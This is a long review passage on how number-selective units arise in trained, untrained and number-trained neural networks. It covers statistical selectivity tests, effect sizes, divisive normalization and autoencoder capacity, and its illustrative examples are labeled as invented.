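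The false-positive rate also stays at about 1% however many images are used. If the 9.6% had arisen by chance, the share should have remained roughly constant instead of falling. Zero is below the chance level. Apart from units that never respond to any dot image, which cannot pass, a share of zero means that nearly every unit responded differently to the three image sets.

This also explains why units dropped out. At most about 370 of the original 3,601 should have passed the number condition by chance. The average responses of the rest really did differ between numbers, whatever the cause, and adding images makes such a difference easier to detect. These units must therefore have failed the other two conditions, because the larger sample revealed effects of image set that seven images per condition had been too few to detect.

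### Why more images change the verdict

Two of the three conditions only require that the analysis detect no effect, so small experiments let through units that respond to area or another cue. Very large experiments exclude units for differences too small to matter. The three image sets contain dots of different sizes and shapes, so it would be surprising if any unit's average response were exactly the same for all of them.

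The following calculation, which uses invented units and comes from neither paper, shows both faults. Unit A, from the earlier example with 4, 8 and 16 dots, responds most to 8 dots, and its averages are nearly the same in all three image sets. Unit B follows total dot area. Unit C has the same averages as unit B but much more scatter, with a variance of 10 within each cell instead of 1. The table shows the result for the interaction between number and image set, assuming that the averages stay the same as the experimenter adds images. Both units meet the other two conditions in every row.

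| Images per cell | Unit A (tuned to 8) | Unit C (follows total area) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $F = 0.3$, p ≈ 0.9: passes | $F = 2.2$, p ≈ 0.08: passes |
| 20 | $F = 0.9$, p ≈ 0.5: passes | $F = 6.2$, p ≈ 0.0001: fails |
| 80 | $F = 3.5$, p ≈ 0.008: fails | $F = 25$, p far below 0.0001: fails |

With seven images per cell, the test accepts a unit that responds only to area. With 80, it rejects a unit whose response to 8 dots ranges only from 4.8 to 5.2 across the image sets. Twenty images happen to give the right answer for both, but the best number would be different for units with more or less scatter. The fall from 9.6% to zero would therefore be expected whether most of the units were like unit C or like unit A, and we can't tell which from Zhang and Wu's curve.

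An effect-size criterion would ask how large each effect is instead of whether the experiment can detect it. One common measure is the share of the variation in a unit's responses that each factor accounts for:

$$\eta^2_{\text{factor}} = \frac{\text{variation due to the factor}}{\text{total variation}}$$

For unit A, number accounts for about 60% of the variation, and image set and the interaction together account for less than 1%. For unit C, the figures are about 19% and 10%. A researcher could require the second figure to be no more than a tenth of the first, which would accept unit A and reject units B and C. This limit is arbitrary, but readers can see it and argue about it, whereas the limit implied by a significance test changes with the number of images.

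More images would still be useful, since seven images per cell give only a rough estimate of these shares and chance differences between cells tend to inflate them. With an effect-size criterion, extra images make the estimate more precise without making the standard stricter. Zhang and Wu told their reviewers that the average $\eta^2$ for number among the selective units fell from 0.25 to 0.08 as they went from 5 to 100 images per condition. Neither they nor Nasr and colleagues give the corresponding figures for image set and the interaction, so it is unclear how many of the 3,601 units would have passed an effect-size test. Such a test also would not settle the question of density, since a unit that responds to the number of dots per unit of area could pass it as easily as the significance test.

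### Nu-Net, a network trained on number

Zhang and Wu also trained a network with the same design, which they called Nu-Net, to name the number of dots in an image. They gave it 9,600 training images, 200 per condition, and sixteen possible answers, one for each number in the images. On new images of the same kinds, it chose the right number 95.6% of the time. In its last layer, 68.4% of the units passed the test for number selectivity, and about 60% still passed with 100 images per condition.

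This is the strongest part of their case. It shows that a large sample does not automatically exclude units, and that a network of this design can develop units whose responses depend very little on the image set. Training on photographs did not produce any that passed at that sample size. The comparison is not entirely even, though, because Nu-Net was trained on these same three image sets and had to give the same answer whichever set an image came from. Its training therefore directly favored the property that the test measures.

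Zhang and Wu then tested Nu-Net on images in which object sizes varied 50% more than in training. They don't explain what this means for each image set, but if it refers to the spread of dot radii in the standard set, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 pixels to about 1, a change that a person would barely notice. Nu-Net's overall accuracy fell to 64.2%. It was 95% for one dot, 88% for four, 61% for sixteen and 36% for thirty. The share of selective units fell steadily as Zhang and Wu added images, and reached zero at 100 images per condition.

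They take this as evidence that Nu-Net had not learned an abstract concept of number, which seems right. A system that picked out and counted each dot should hardly be affected by slightly larger or smaller dots. Nu-Net seems to have learned a relation between image and number that held for the dot sizes it had seen.

The same result also undermines Zhang and Wu's argument about the first network. On the new images, Nu-Net chose the right number out of sixteen 64% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing, and in the cases that Zhang and Wu show, its answers clustered around the correct number. Its last layer clearly contained a lot of information about the number of dots, yet no unit passed with 100 images per condition. A network can therefore estimate number fairly well even when none of its units pass, so Zhang and Wu cannot infer from zero passing units that the object-recognition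 network has no number sense. They do not discuss the 81% that Nasr and colleagues obtained on the matching task, which is more direct evidence of whether that network has a number sense.

Zhang and Wu took Nu-Net's better performance on small sets as a hint of something like subitizing. A simpler explanation is that the possible answers for small sets were proportionally further apart. Nu-Net had to distinguish 2 from 1 and 4, with no option for 3, but 28 from 26 and 30. Any system whose estimates follow Weber's law would do better on the first task, even without a separate mechanism for small numbers.

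The reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, were also unconvinced. In the published reviews, one objected that Zhang and Wu had varied only the size of the objects, not their shape, density or color. The area chair, who accepted the paper, asked them to replace their claims about subitizing with the more modest claim that the network performed better on unfamiliar images when the numbers were small. Zhang and Wu made this change in the published abstract.

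### The untrained copy and later replies

By the same calculation, the 12.8% in the untrained network cannot be due to chance either. Some property of the dot images that changes with number must reach the last layer even through random connections. Nasr and colleagues had suggested that selectivity for number arises as a by-product of training on natural images. This result weakens that explanation more than it weakens the finding that number-selective units exist. If a network that was never trained on photographs has at least as many passing units, their share in the trained network is no evidence that training produced them.

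Zhang and Wu believed the untrained result was absurd and took it as proof of a statistical error, but one of their reviewers asked whether the design of a convolutional network might support some estimation of numerosity without any training. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, took this view of the units they found in a network with scrambled connections, and presented them as a discovery that might explain how an inborn number sense begins.

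The closest the original laboratory has come to a reply is Nasr and Nieder's 2021 study of units tuned to zero, which does not cite Zhang and Wu. It used 600 images, 40 per condition, and found that 10.5% of the units passed, whereas Zhang and Wu's results suggest it should be less than 2%. Differences between the experiments could explain this gap. Nasr and Nieder's main test covered only zero to four dots, and they added random noise to the network's units so that blank images would not all produce the same response. Noise increases the scatter within conditions, which makes small effects of image set harder to detect and so helps units pass.

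### The same doubt about neurons

Another of Zhang and Wu's reviewers wondered how confident anyone can be that the tuning curves measured in biological neurons have to do with number, if random networks also produce convincing ones. The area chair described the paper as a warning to neuroscientists against relying too heavily on the selectivity of individual neurons.

The doubt is reasonable because the test came from research on neurons and has the same weakness there. Neurons fire irregularly and experimenters can record each one for only a limited time, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect of dot area. The calculation for unit C also applies to such a cell. Zhang and Wu retested the network with 80 new displays per condition, but nobody can repeat the recording of a neuron that way to see whether it still passes.

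Chance is a poor explanation for the neurons, as it is for the network. About five of Nieder and Merten's 519 cells would be expected to pass the test by chance, but 150 passed. The test doesn't show whether those 150 cells respond to number or to something that varies with it, or how many would remain under a criterion based on effect size.

For neurons, however, researchers have evidence that doesn't depend on this test. For example, some cells also respond to the number of sounds, and number neurons are linked to the direction of a monkey's errors in the handle task.

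The reviewer who raised the doubt about neurons also suggested training a linear probe on networks instead of counting selective units. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the activity of the whole layer as input, and the test measures how well it tells different numbers apart. A network might represent numerosity in the combined activity of many units, none of which is selective by itself, and a larger share of selective units need not mean a better number sense.

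## Untrained networks: how random connections can produce number tuning

Kim and colleagues treated the number-selective units in their untrained network as a discovery, whereas Zhang and Wu had taken such units as a sign of a faulty test. Kim and colleagues proposed that a unit with random connections can be tuned to an intermediate number if it adds up some responses that rise with number and others that fall with it.

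### Scrambling AlexNet

Kim and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers. The same five researchers described how they undid its training in an earlier conference abstract (Jang and colleagues). They took a trained copy and randomly shuffled the weights of the filters in each convolutional layer. This destroys the visual patterns the filters had learned to detect, but leaves the average and spread of each layer's weights unchanged.

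They then showed the network images of 1 to 30 dots in three sets with different controls, and applied the usual three-part test. In the last convolutional layer, 9.58% of the units (about 4,100 of 43,264) passed, nearly ten times the share expected by chance. The tuning curves widened in proportion to the preferred number, in keeping with Weber's law.

*Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021), a summary from the researchers' own university, describes the network as randomly initialized, which normally means drawing new weights rather than shuffling trained ones. The difference could matter because shuffled weights keep the spread that training on photographs produced. In work from the same laboratory, Song, Baek and colleagues found units in a scrambled AlexNet that responded more to faces than to other images (*Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously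 in untrained deep neural networks*, 2020). When they drew random weights with only 52% of the trained network's spread, the number of these units dropped abruptly.

Jang and colleagues tested whether the responses of the number-selective units were enough to judge which of two images contained more dots. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, on those responses alone, and it could do the task. According to KAIST Breakthroughs, it also succeeded when the image with more dots had the smaller total area or the smaller dots. KAIST Breakthroughs concludes that the units encode abstract number independently of other visual cues.

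That conclusion is too strong. For example, eight dots with a radius of 8 pixels are larger and cover more total area than sixteen dots with a radius of 5 (about 1,610 pixels against 1,260), so a classifier that used either dot size or total area would choose the wrong image. But the sixteen dots have a longer total edge (about 503 pixels against 402), and if both sets occupy regions of the same size, the sixteen are also denser. A classifier that compared edge length or density would therefore get this pair right. Separating these cues from number requires images in which they also conflict with number. Cho, Lee and colleagues later used conflicting cues to compare trained and untrained networks.

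The classifier was also trained with correct answers, even though the network was not. The experiment therefore shows that the random layers preserve information about which image has more dots in a form that a simple classifier can learn to use. It doesn't show that an untrained system would judge number without any training on how to use its units' responses.

### What the two interpretations assume

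Zhang and Wu's argument assumes that number sense has to be learned. The evidence from newly hatched chicks and newborn infants makes this doubtful.

Kim and colleagues assumed that a randomly connected AlexNet is a reasonable model of a visual system before experience, and that a unit that passes the test is equivalent to a number neuron. The evidence from newborns makes the first assumption more interesting but does not support the second. Units in a random network could pass because they follow density, while newborn animals could judge number in some other way.

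An untrained network also has a good deal of structure, because its designers chose the small patches, the shared weights and the pooling. A network that applies the same random filter everywhere and combines the results will respond systematically to how much of a repeated pattern an image contains. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2017) had already reported some number discrimination in a network before learning, and attributed it to the network's architecture.

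### Adding a rising and a falling response

Suppose two units in an early layer have monotonic responses to number. One response rises quickly and then levels off, while the other stays high at first and then drops. A unit in the next layer multiplies each response by a weight, adds the results, subtracts a threshold of 10 and replaces anything negative with zero. The numbers in this table are invented.

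| | 1 dot | 2 dots | 4 dots | 8 dots | 16 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising input | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Falling input | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Output, weights 1 (rising) and 1 (falling) | 0 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 0 |
| Output, weights 1 (rising) and 2 (falling) | 10 | **12** | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Output, weights 2 (rising) and 1 (falling) | 0 | 7 | 11 | **12** | 10 |

With equal weights, the output peaks at 4 although neither input does. Doubling the weight of the falling input moves the peak to 2, and doubling the weight of the rising input moves it to 8. Jang and colleagues simulated the same process with random weights and obtained units tuned to every number they tested. The units tuned to small numbers combined strong falling inputs with weak rising ones.

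The peak depends on the inputs being curved. From 1 dot to 2, the rising input gains 4 and the falling input loses only 1, so the sum goes up. From 8 to 16, the gain is 1 and the loss is 4, so the sum goes down. If both inputs changed by 2.5 at every step, any weighted sum of them would also change by a constant amount, and the output would be flat or highest at one end. The threshold only cuts off the lower part of the curve, which makes an existing peak look sharper but can't create one.

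Curved responses arise easily in a network. Each unit has its own threshold, and pooling makes responses level off because a second dot in a block adds nothing if the first has already produced the maximum. A random filter that reacts to the edges of dots can produce a rising response, and one that reacts to empty background can produce a falling response, because the background shrinks as dots fill the image.

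### Why random weights favor the extremes

Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, and most combinations don't produce a peak in the middle. If the rising input has a positive weight and the falling input a negative one, their sum can only rise with number, so the unit prefers 16. With the signs reversed, it prefers 1. If both weights are negative, the sum never exceeds zero, so a unit with a threshold of zero doesn't respond. The unit can prefer 2, 4 or 8 only if both weights are positive and neither is too much larger than the other. In this example, the peak is at 1 if the falling input's weight is more than four times the rising input's, and at 16 if it is less than a quarter of it.

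If both weights come from the same bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, about 77% of the units that respond will prefer 1 or 16, and 23% will prefer one of the three numbers in between. A real unit has thousands of inputs, but the two-input case is still a reasonable guide if all the rising inputs have a similar shape and all the falling inputs do too. The weights on each kind of input then add up to one overall weight, and a sum of many random weights is close to bell-shaped.

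The same arithmetic may explain part of the surplus of units preferring 1 and 30 in the trained network of Nasr and colleagues, and the similar surplus among monkey neurons. Random sums of curved responses to brightness would also favor the brightest and darkest images, so this arithmetic isn't specific to number.

### Tracing tuned units back to monotonic ones

Jang and colleagues looked for this pattern in the scrambled AlexNet. As the simulation predicts, units tuned to small numbers received strong inputs from units in the earlier layer whose responses fall as number increases, and units tuned to large numbers received strong inputs from those whose responses rise.

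This result fits their account but is a weak test of it. A unit that responds more to 2 dots than to 30 must receive higher total input for 2 than for 30, and strong connections from units whose response falls as the number rises are one of the most obvious ways to get that. The result would look much the same if many tuned units got their peaks from units in the earlier layer that were already tuned. A better test would be to silence the monotonic units and see whether the tuned ones disappear. Nasr and colleagues tried something like this in their trained network and most tuned units remained, but they had silenced only the few units that met a narrow definition of monotonic.

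The mechanism also does not determine what the units are tuned to. Suppose one input rises with total edge length and the other falls. A unit that combines them will peak at a certain edge length, for example about 176 pixels, the total for four dots with a radius of 7 pixels. Eight dots with half that radius have the same total edge length, so halving the radius would move the unit's peak from 4 to 8. Such a unit should fail the test for number selectivity if there are enough images, but one whose inputs follow the number of dots per unit of area could still pass.

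### Proportion and difference

The same laboratory also studied how untrained networks respond to the relation between the numbers of items in two sets. *Spontaneous emergence of magnitude comparison units in untrained deep neural networks* (Choi, 2022) reports how a randomly initialized AlexNet responded to images of mixed white and black dots. Some units responded selectively to a particular proportion of white to black dots, and others to a particular difference between their numbers, regardless of the total number of dots. Tests with control images indicated that total area did not explain the responses. Experimenters had earlier recorded neurons selective for proportion in the prefrontal and parietal cortex of monkeys.

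The full study, *Comparison of visual quantities in untrained neural networks* (Lee and colleagues, 2023), reports that these units enable the network to compare quantities. The proposed source is again a random sum of monotonic responses from an earlier layer, but here the responses rise with the number of white dots or the number of black dots. According to Choi, the shape of those responses determines which kind of unit results.

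A simplified case shows why the shape matters. Let $w$ be the number of white dots and $b$ the number of black dots, and let a unit subtract its response to black from its response to white. If the inputs grow logarithmically, the unit receives

$$\log w - \log b = \log\frac{w}{b}$$

which is the same for 4 white and 2 black dots as for 16 and 8. It depends only on the proportion. If the inputs grow in a straight line, the unit receives $w - b$, which is 2 in the first case and 8 in the second, so it depends on the difference. Tuning to one particular proportion or difference then requires another bend in the responses, as it does for number.

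So a random network has units selective for number, proportion, difference and faces. *Multiple numerical representations within single units of deep neural networks* (Cho, 2026) examines units that carry more than one of the numerical codes. This variety makes each finding less surprising, because an experimenter searching tens of thousands of random combinations is likely to find some units that respond selectively to almost any property that changes the image in a regular way.

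### The older models

Dehaene and Changeux's 1993 model uses three stages to build tuned units from a running total. Park and Huber (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, describe the first stage as a one-dimensional retina on which each dot is a short line segment. Filters of nine sizes at fifty positions respond to the segments, and strong inhibition between neighboring filters silences all but the one that best matches each dot. Each dot therefore leaves one filter active, whatever its size.

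The second stage adds up this activity into a total that rises with number. In the third stage, detectors respond when the total falls within a certain range. A detector for four can receive excitation from a unit that switches on when the total passes 3.5 and inhibition from another that switches on at 4.5. This works like adding a rising and a falling response, because inhibition from a rising unit has the same effect as excitation from a falling one.

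Dehaene and Changeux set the connections by hand. According to *The Challenge of Modeling the Acquisition of Mathematical Concepts*, their design reflected the assumption that the ability is present at birth. Verguts and Fias (2004) showed that a network could learn a similar arrangement. They trained it to output the number of items in a display that had already reduced each item to a mark at one location. Monotonic summation units developed between the display and the units tuned to number. Kim and colleagues obtained both kinds of unit without hand-set connections or training.

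In both older models, however, each object contributes an equal amount to the total, so the total is a count of objects. Dehaene and Changeux achieved this through competition between filters, and Verguts and Fias by starting from a display in which the items were already separated. No known mechanism in a scrambled AlexNet makes each object contribute equally.

### A number signal from filters and division

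Park and Huber looked for the simplest network that produces a signal for number from raw images without training. Theirs has one layer, and its filters are fixed rather than random. The filters are of the center-surround type, which respond to a bright spot on a darker background and are common in early vision. Each one subtracts a broad blur of the image from a narrower blur:

$$\Gamma(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}} - \frac{1}{2\pi K^2\sigma^2}\,e^{-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2K^2\sigma^2}}$$

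Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the center and $K = 1.6$ makes the surround somewhat wider. The two parts cancel over an area of even brightness. Park and Huber used six sizes, with $\sigma$ from 1 to 32 pixels, so the smallest filters pick up the edges of dots and the largest cover most of the array. They placed one filter of each size at every pixel of a 200 by 200 image, for a total of 240,000 units, and set negative responses to zero.

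The summed output of these filters barely depended on dot spacing because two effects canceled out. Small filters respond more when dots are far apart, since neighboring dots no longer fall into their surrounds, while large filters respond more when several close dots fill their centers together. But the output grew with dot size as much as with number, so at this stage it effectively measured total area.

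The next step, divisive normalization, divides each unit's response by the activity around it, as many circuits in the brain do:

$$R_i = \frac{D_i^{\gamma}}{c + \sum_j \eta_{ij} D_j^{\gamma}}, \qquad \eta_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/r}$$

$D_i$ is the filter's output and $R_i$ the normalized response. The sum runs over units of all six sizes, and $\eta_{ij}$ gives less weight to units at a greater distance $d_{ij}$. The constant $c$ is 1 and prevents division by zero. In the main simulations $\gamma$ was 2 and $r$ was twice the filter's $\sigma$, so larger filters were normalized over wider neighborhoods.

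The division limits how much activity any one neighborhood can contribute, so the total depends mostly on how many separate neighborhoods are active. In an invented example, a small dot drives one unit to a response of 3, and a large dot drives ten units to 3, all so close together that $\eta$ is about 1. Before normalization, the totals are 3 and 30. After normalization, the small dot gives $9/(1+9) = 0.90$, while each of the large dot's units gives $9/(1+90)$, or about 0.099, for a total of 0.99. Three small dots far apart give 2.70.

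Park and Huber measured this with 3,500 images of 5 to 20 dots that varied independently in number, size and spacing. They defined "size" as the area of one dot multiplied by the total area of all dots, and "spacing" as the area of the region that holds the dots multiplied by the region's area per dot. Doubling the number raised the response by 57.7% of its average, compared with 6.5% for doubling "size" and 3.2% for doubling "spacing". Doubling the area of every dot quadruples "size", so by these figures it raises the response by about 13%.

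Their scheme also lets us compare the signal with the usual alternatives. The table shows the size of each effect relative to the effect of number, which is set at 1. The first four rows follow from the definitions of the quantities, and the last two come from Park and Huber's simulations.

| Signal | Number | Size | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dots | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total area | 1 | 1 | 0 |
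| Total edge length | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dots per unit of area | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Filters before normalization | 1 | about 1 | about 0 |
| Filters after normalization | 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The normalized signal is closer to number than to edge length, and it is clearly not density. Because this analysis measures the size of each effect, it gives stronger evidence than the share of units that pass a test. The result holds for the range of images tested. With very small, densely packed dots, the response to number was weaker, and size and spacing had moderate effects.

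### Does the signal count objects?

The network does not find the outline of each dot or mark dots as counted, and its errors reflect this. Its response was 6% lower for irregularly placed dots than for evenly spaced ones, and 3% lower for dots grouped in pairs. It was 5.9% lower when the dots varied greatly in size but kept the same total area. People also underestimate all three kinds of array, by about 5.5% for mixed sizes in one experiment. Park and Huber could not reproduce these illusions without the normalization step.

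Joining the dots into pairs with thin lines is a more informative test, because it halves the number of separate objects while hardly changing the image. A count of connected objects would fall by half, but people's estimates fall by up to 20%, and the network's response fell by 6%. Park and Huber suggest that a further layer of filters for elongated shapes might increase the effect. Without that layer, the network's response follows number closely when the dots are separate but changes little when they are joined, which suggests that it measures something like the number of separate patches of contrast. The human result fits neither kind of count well, since the lines lower people's estimates, but by much less than half.

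According to a competing account, activity in the first visual area follows the image's contrast energy rather than number. Park and Huber object that the brain imaging study behind this account measured contrast energy only up to a cutoff that depends on the size and grouping of the dots, and that the visual system could not know this cutoff in advance. They agree that separating the two accounts will take further work.

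Park and Huber's network could complement the scrambled AlexNet. Its output only rises with number, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of number, so it has no tuned units, but a later layer could build tuned units from these rising responses. The original AlexNet also uses a form of divisive normalization, between different filters at the same position, which may be one reason its random layers carry information about number. But Park and Huber point out that in deep networks like AlexNet, many units respond to size and other cues and only a few to number, whereas the overall activity of early visual cortex depends mainly on number.

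### From random networks to newborn brains

A single untrained network with tuned units shows that tuning doesn't require training, but not that newborn brains get their number neurons from random wiring. Genes and spontaneous activity shape the brain's connections before birth, so they aren't random, and evolution could have produced a more specialized circuit. The random-wiring account predicts that number tuning should be common in any visual system with layers, thresholds and enough units, so it can be tested by looking for exceptions.

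*Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* describes a network with layers modeled on successive areas of the brain, ending with the intraparietal sulcus, the fold where Nieder's group found number neurons in monkeys. The researchers compared tuning curves in each layer with those recorded in monkeys. In the intraparietal layer, they found sharply tuned curves like the monkeys' only after training on number. They found no such curves in the layers modeled on early visual areas.

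Research on other kinds of selectivity also suggests that random connections may produce many weakly selective units but few strongly selective ones. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in trained networks but not in untrained ones. Its criterion was much stricter than the one usually used for number. It required a difference that chance would produce less than once in a hundred billion tests, and then checked the units on new images. Song and colleagues, who had found face-selective units in a scrambled AlexNet, required only a significantly higher response to faces. Counting the units that pass such a lenient test will not show whether they are weakly or strongly selective.

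## Networks trained on dot images or taught to count

Neither Nasr and colleagues' object classifier nor Kim and colleagues' scrambled network had been given dot arrays before testing. Other researchers have trained networks on images of sets, either to reproduce the images or to output the number of items.

### Reproducing images without labels

In *Emergence of a 'visual number sense' in hierarchical generative models*, Stoianov and Zorzi (2012) trained a deep belief network on 51,200 images of up to 32 objects, without giving it the number of objects in each image. This type of network learns to regenerate its input from the activity of its deeper layers.

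Some units in the deepest layer responded to the number of objects and hardly at all to their total area. Their responses were monotonic, like those of the cells that Roitman and colleagues recorded in the lateral intraparietal area. The logarithm of the number explained 82% of the variation in the units' average activity.

A simple classifier trained on this layer then judged whether new images contained more objects than a reference number, either 8 or 16, and was right 93% of the time. Its results for the two reference numbers coincided when plotted against the ratio of the number of objects to the reference number, as Weber's law predicts. The Weber fraction $w$ was 0.15, about the same as in human adults. Reliable discrimination requires a proportional difference of roughly $2w$, or 30%, so the classifier could tell 16 from about 21.

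Total edge length alone can't explain these judgments. Eight squares that cover 192 pixels have the same total edge length, about 157 pixels, as sixteen that cover 96, so a classifier that used only edge length would confuse them. The actual classifier gave nearly the same results at every total area from 64 to 192 pixels. Density is also unlikely to explain the judgments, because $w$ rose only to 0.17 on images that showed each number at two densities.

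Most units in the network's first hidden layer responded to local contrast, much like Park and Huber's center-surround filters. The monotonic units in the next layer received strong input from the filters in their part of the image, and inhibition from a few units that followed total area. An idealized calculation shows why this combination works. For $n$ squares with sides of length $s$, let $E$ be the total edge length and $A$ the total area:

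$$\frac{E^2}{A} = \frac{(4sn)^2}{s^2n} = 16n$$

The size of the squares cancels out. On a logarithmic scale, the calculation is a subtraction, which a unit can approximate with excitation from edge detectors and inhibition from area detectors. The calculation is less accurate when the squares differ in size. For example, it gives 1.6 objects for two squares with sides of 2 and 6 pixels.

This calculation does not separate one square from another, and joining two squares with a thin line would hardly change the result. Stoianov and Zorzi likewise state that their network does not pick out individual objects. A code can therefore track number closely across changes in area and density without counting.

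### What learning adds to random connections

Zorzi and Testolin repeated the experiment to see how much the result depended on learning. They used fixed center-surround filters in the first hidden layer and random weights in the second, then tested the network before and after it learned to reproduce the images. The table shows its accuracy at comparing two sets whose numbers were in a 1:2 ratio.

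| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic units that follow number | 23 | 62 |
| Number-selective units | 108 | 135 |
| Weber fraction | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy when other cues agree with number | 99% | 97% |
| Accuracy when other cues conflict with number | 65% | 96% |

The other cues were total area, total edge length and item size. In the conflicting pairs, all three were greater in the set with fewer items. Before learning, these cues strongly influenced the judgments but did not completely determine them. If they had, accuracy on conflicting pairs would have been well below 50%.

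Learning nearly eliminated the effect of conflicting cues but increased the count of number-selective units by only a quarter. This is a problem for studies that count such units in untrained networks, because a random network can have almost as many as a trained one and still be much more affected by conflicting cues. Zorzi and Testolin's test for selectivity controlled only for total area, so some of the 108 units may have responded to edge length or another cue rather than number.

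These networks learned without labels, but number was prominent in their training data. The images contained only sets of objects, and a network that reproduces such images has to preserve a lot of information related to number. Stoianov and Zorzi leave open whether the same code would emerge from natural images, where number is less prominent. Their result therefore can't explain why number-selective units appear in a network trained on photographs.

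Networks may also learn about number from sources other than images of sets. In *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, Kondapaneni and Perona describe a model that learned to estimate number and to subitize small sets without explicit teaching.

### Encoding capacity and the precision of estimates

D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, studied how the precision of number judgments depends on how much information a network keeps about an image. They trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on 50,000 images of 1 to 50 black squares.

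The encoder reduces each image of 65,536 pixels to 256 noisy values. For each value, it sets the center and width of a bell curve, and the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. The wider the curve, the less information the draw carries about the image.

Encoding capacity is the total amount of information that the 256 values carry about an image. D'Amato and colleagues measured it in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits, and set it through the quantity that training minimizes:

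$$\mathcal{L} = D + \beta\,|R - C|$$

$D$ is the error in the rebuilt image, $R$ is the information the values carry, and $C$ is the chosen capacity. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for carrying more or less than $C$.

A low capacity makes the values noisy, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the draws for one value have a standard deviation of 1 across all images, and part of this variation is noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The value then carries about $\ln(1/\sigma)$ nats. If all 256 values share 50 nats equally, each carries about 0.2 nats and $\sigma$ is 0.82, so noise accounts for most of the variation. With 500 nats, $\sigma$ falls to 0.14.

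D'Amato and colleagues estimated that an ideal code would need about 511 nats to record the position and size of every square in a 50-square image. They trained networks at 14 capacities from 50 to 5,000 nats. They then trained linear probes on the compressed values, one to estimate the number of squares and another to judge whether it was above or below 25. For comparison, they also trained networks at the lowest and highest capacities with the correct number as an additional training signal.

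| Training | Capacity | Average error in estimates | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing images only | 50 nats | 5.08 | 0.39 |
| Reproducing images only | 5,000 nats | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| Images and correct numbers | 50 nats | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| Images and correct numbers | 5,000 nats | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Without number labels, the network could tell 25 from about 31 at the highest capacity, but only from about 45 at the lowest. Errors fell steeply with the first increases in capacity and then leveled off. Labels helped at both extremes, but a network trained with labels at a capacity of 50 nats was still much less precise than one trained without labels at 5,000 nats.

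The 50-nat network also underestimated large sets and did badly on images of very small squares. Both faults may have the same cause. Total area was roughly constant in the training images, so larger sets had smaller squares, which a noisy code probably loses first.

Item size could also have served as a substitute for number in these images. D'Amato and colleagues checked this with pairs of dot arrays that varied separately in number, size and spacing. They trained a classifier to choose the array with more dots and measured how much each property influenced its choices. Number had the most influence at high capacity, but size mattered more when capacity was low. The effect of spacing hardly depended on capacity. Human adults relied on number about as much as networks with a capacity of 300 to 1,000 nats.

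Most of the 256 values in the codes were again monotonic, rising or falling across the whole range from 1 to 50, including in the network that had received the correct numbers.

### Weber's law without a tight limit or skewed data

Cheyette and Piantadosi propose that Weber's law arises because the brain has limited capacity and represents small numbers more precisely, since they are more common. D'Amato and colleagues argue that neither a particular capacity limit nor a surplus of small sets is necessary. Their largest network had nearly ten times the estimated capacity limit of 511 nats, and all numbers from 1 to 50 were equally common in its training images, yet its errors still grew with number (correlation 0.98).

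That correlation is weaker evidence for Weber's law than it seems. The law requires errors to grow in proportion to number, but errors that grew with the square root of number would also give a correlation of 0.98 over this range. The Weber fractions are better evidence, because the largest network's were similar at two reference numbers, 0.11 at 25 and 0.12 at 14, though the two were measured on different sets of images.

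D'Amato and colleagues don't isolate the cause of these proportional errors, but a plausible one is that the networks derive number from other quantities. Suppose a network in effect divides total area by the typical area of an item. If it misjudges item area by 10%, its estimate will be off by about half an item for 5 items and about five for 50. The percentage error stays the same even if the network has plenty of capacity and sees every number equally often. A network that separated and counted the squares would not have this source of proportional error.

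### Exact answers from one pass

Creatore, Sabathiel and Solstad (2021), in *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models*, trained a deep belief network and a convolutional network to give exact numbers. The deep belief network developed monotonic units, and its answers had the usual pattern of approximate estimation. The convolutional network gave nearly perfect answers, which Creatore and colleagues traced to units tuned to the step from one number to the next.

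These units work together like the marks on a thermometer. In an idealized version, one unit switches on when there is at least one item, another when there are at least two, and so on, so three items activate three units. Each added item activates one more unit and so changes the combined response by the same amount, whereas the response of a unit that follows the logarithm of number changes less with each added item.

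An exact answer doesn't show that the network counted, since a unit could switch on at a particular combination of edge length and area. Creatore and colleagues attribute the exact answers to pattern recognition that processes the whole image in parallel. Nu-Net, which Zhang and Wu trained on number, also gave mostly correct answers, but not when object sizes varied a little more than in training.

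### How number training changes units that were already tuned

In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry and colleagues tracked individual units in a network as they trained it to identify the number of dots in an image, from 1 to 9. The network, whose layers are modeled on brain areas, could already recognize objects. The 36,000 training images covered eight combinations of dot size, total area and convex hull, balanced so that no single cue consistently indicated the number. Accuracy on new images rose from 13% to 77% after one pass through the training images, and eventually to 99.6%.

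Few of the original number-selective units kept their preferred number after training. In the last layer, 2.9% did, while 17% switched to another number and 80% lost their selectivity. The units that were selective after training responded much more consistently across the eight types of image. Mistry and colleagues measured how well the order of a unit's responses to the nine numbers agreed across these types, and the average rose from 0.34 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

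Even so, after training, 86% of the units in the last layer responded to both number and image type. The network was almost always right, although most of its units would fail the test for number selectivity.

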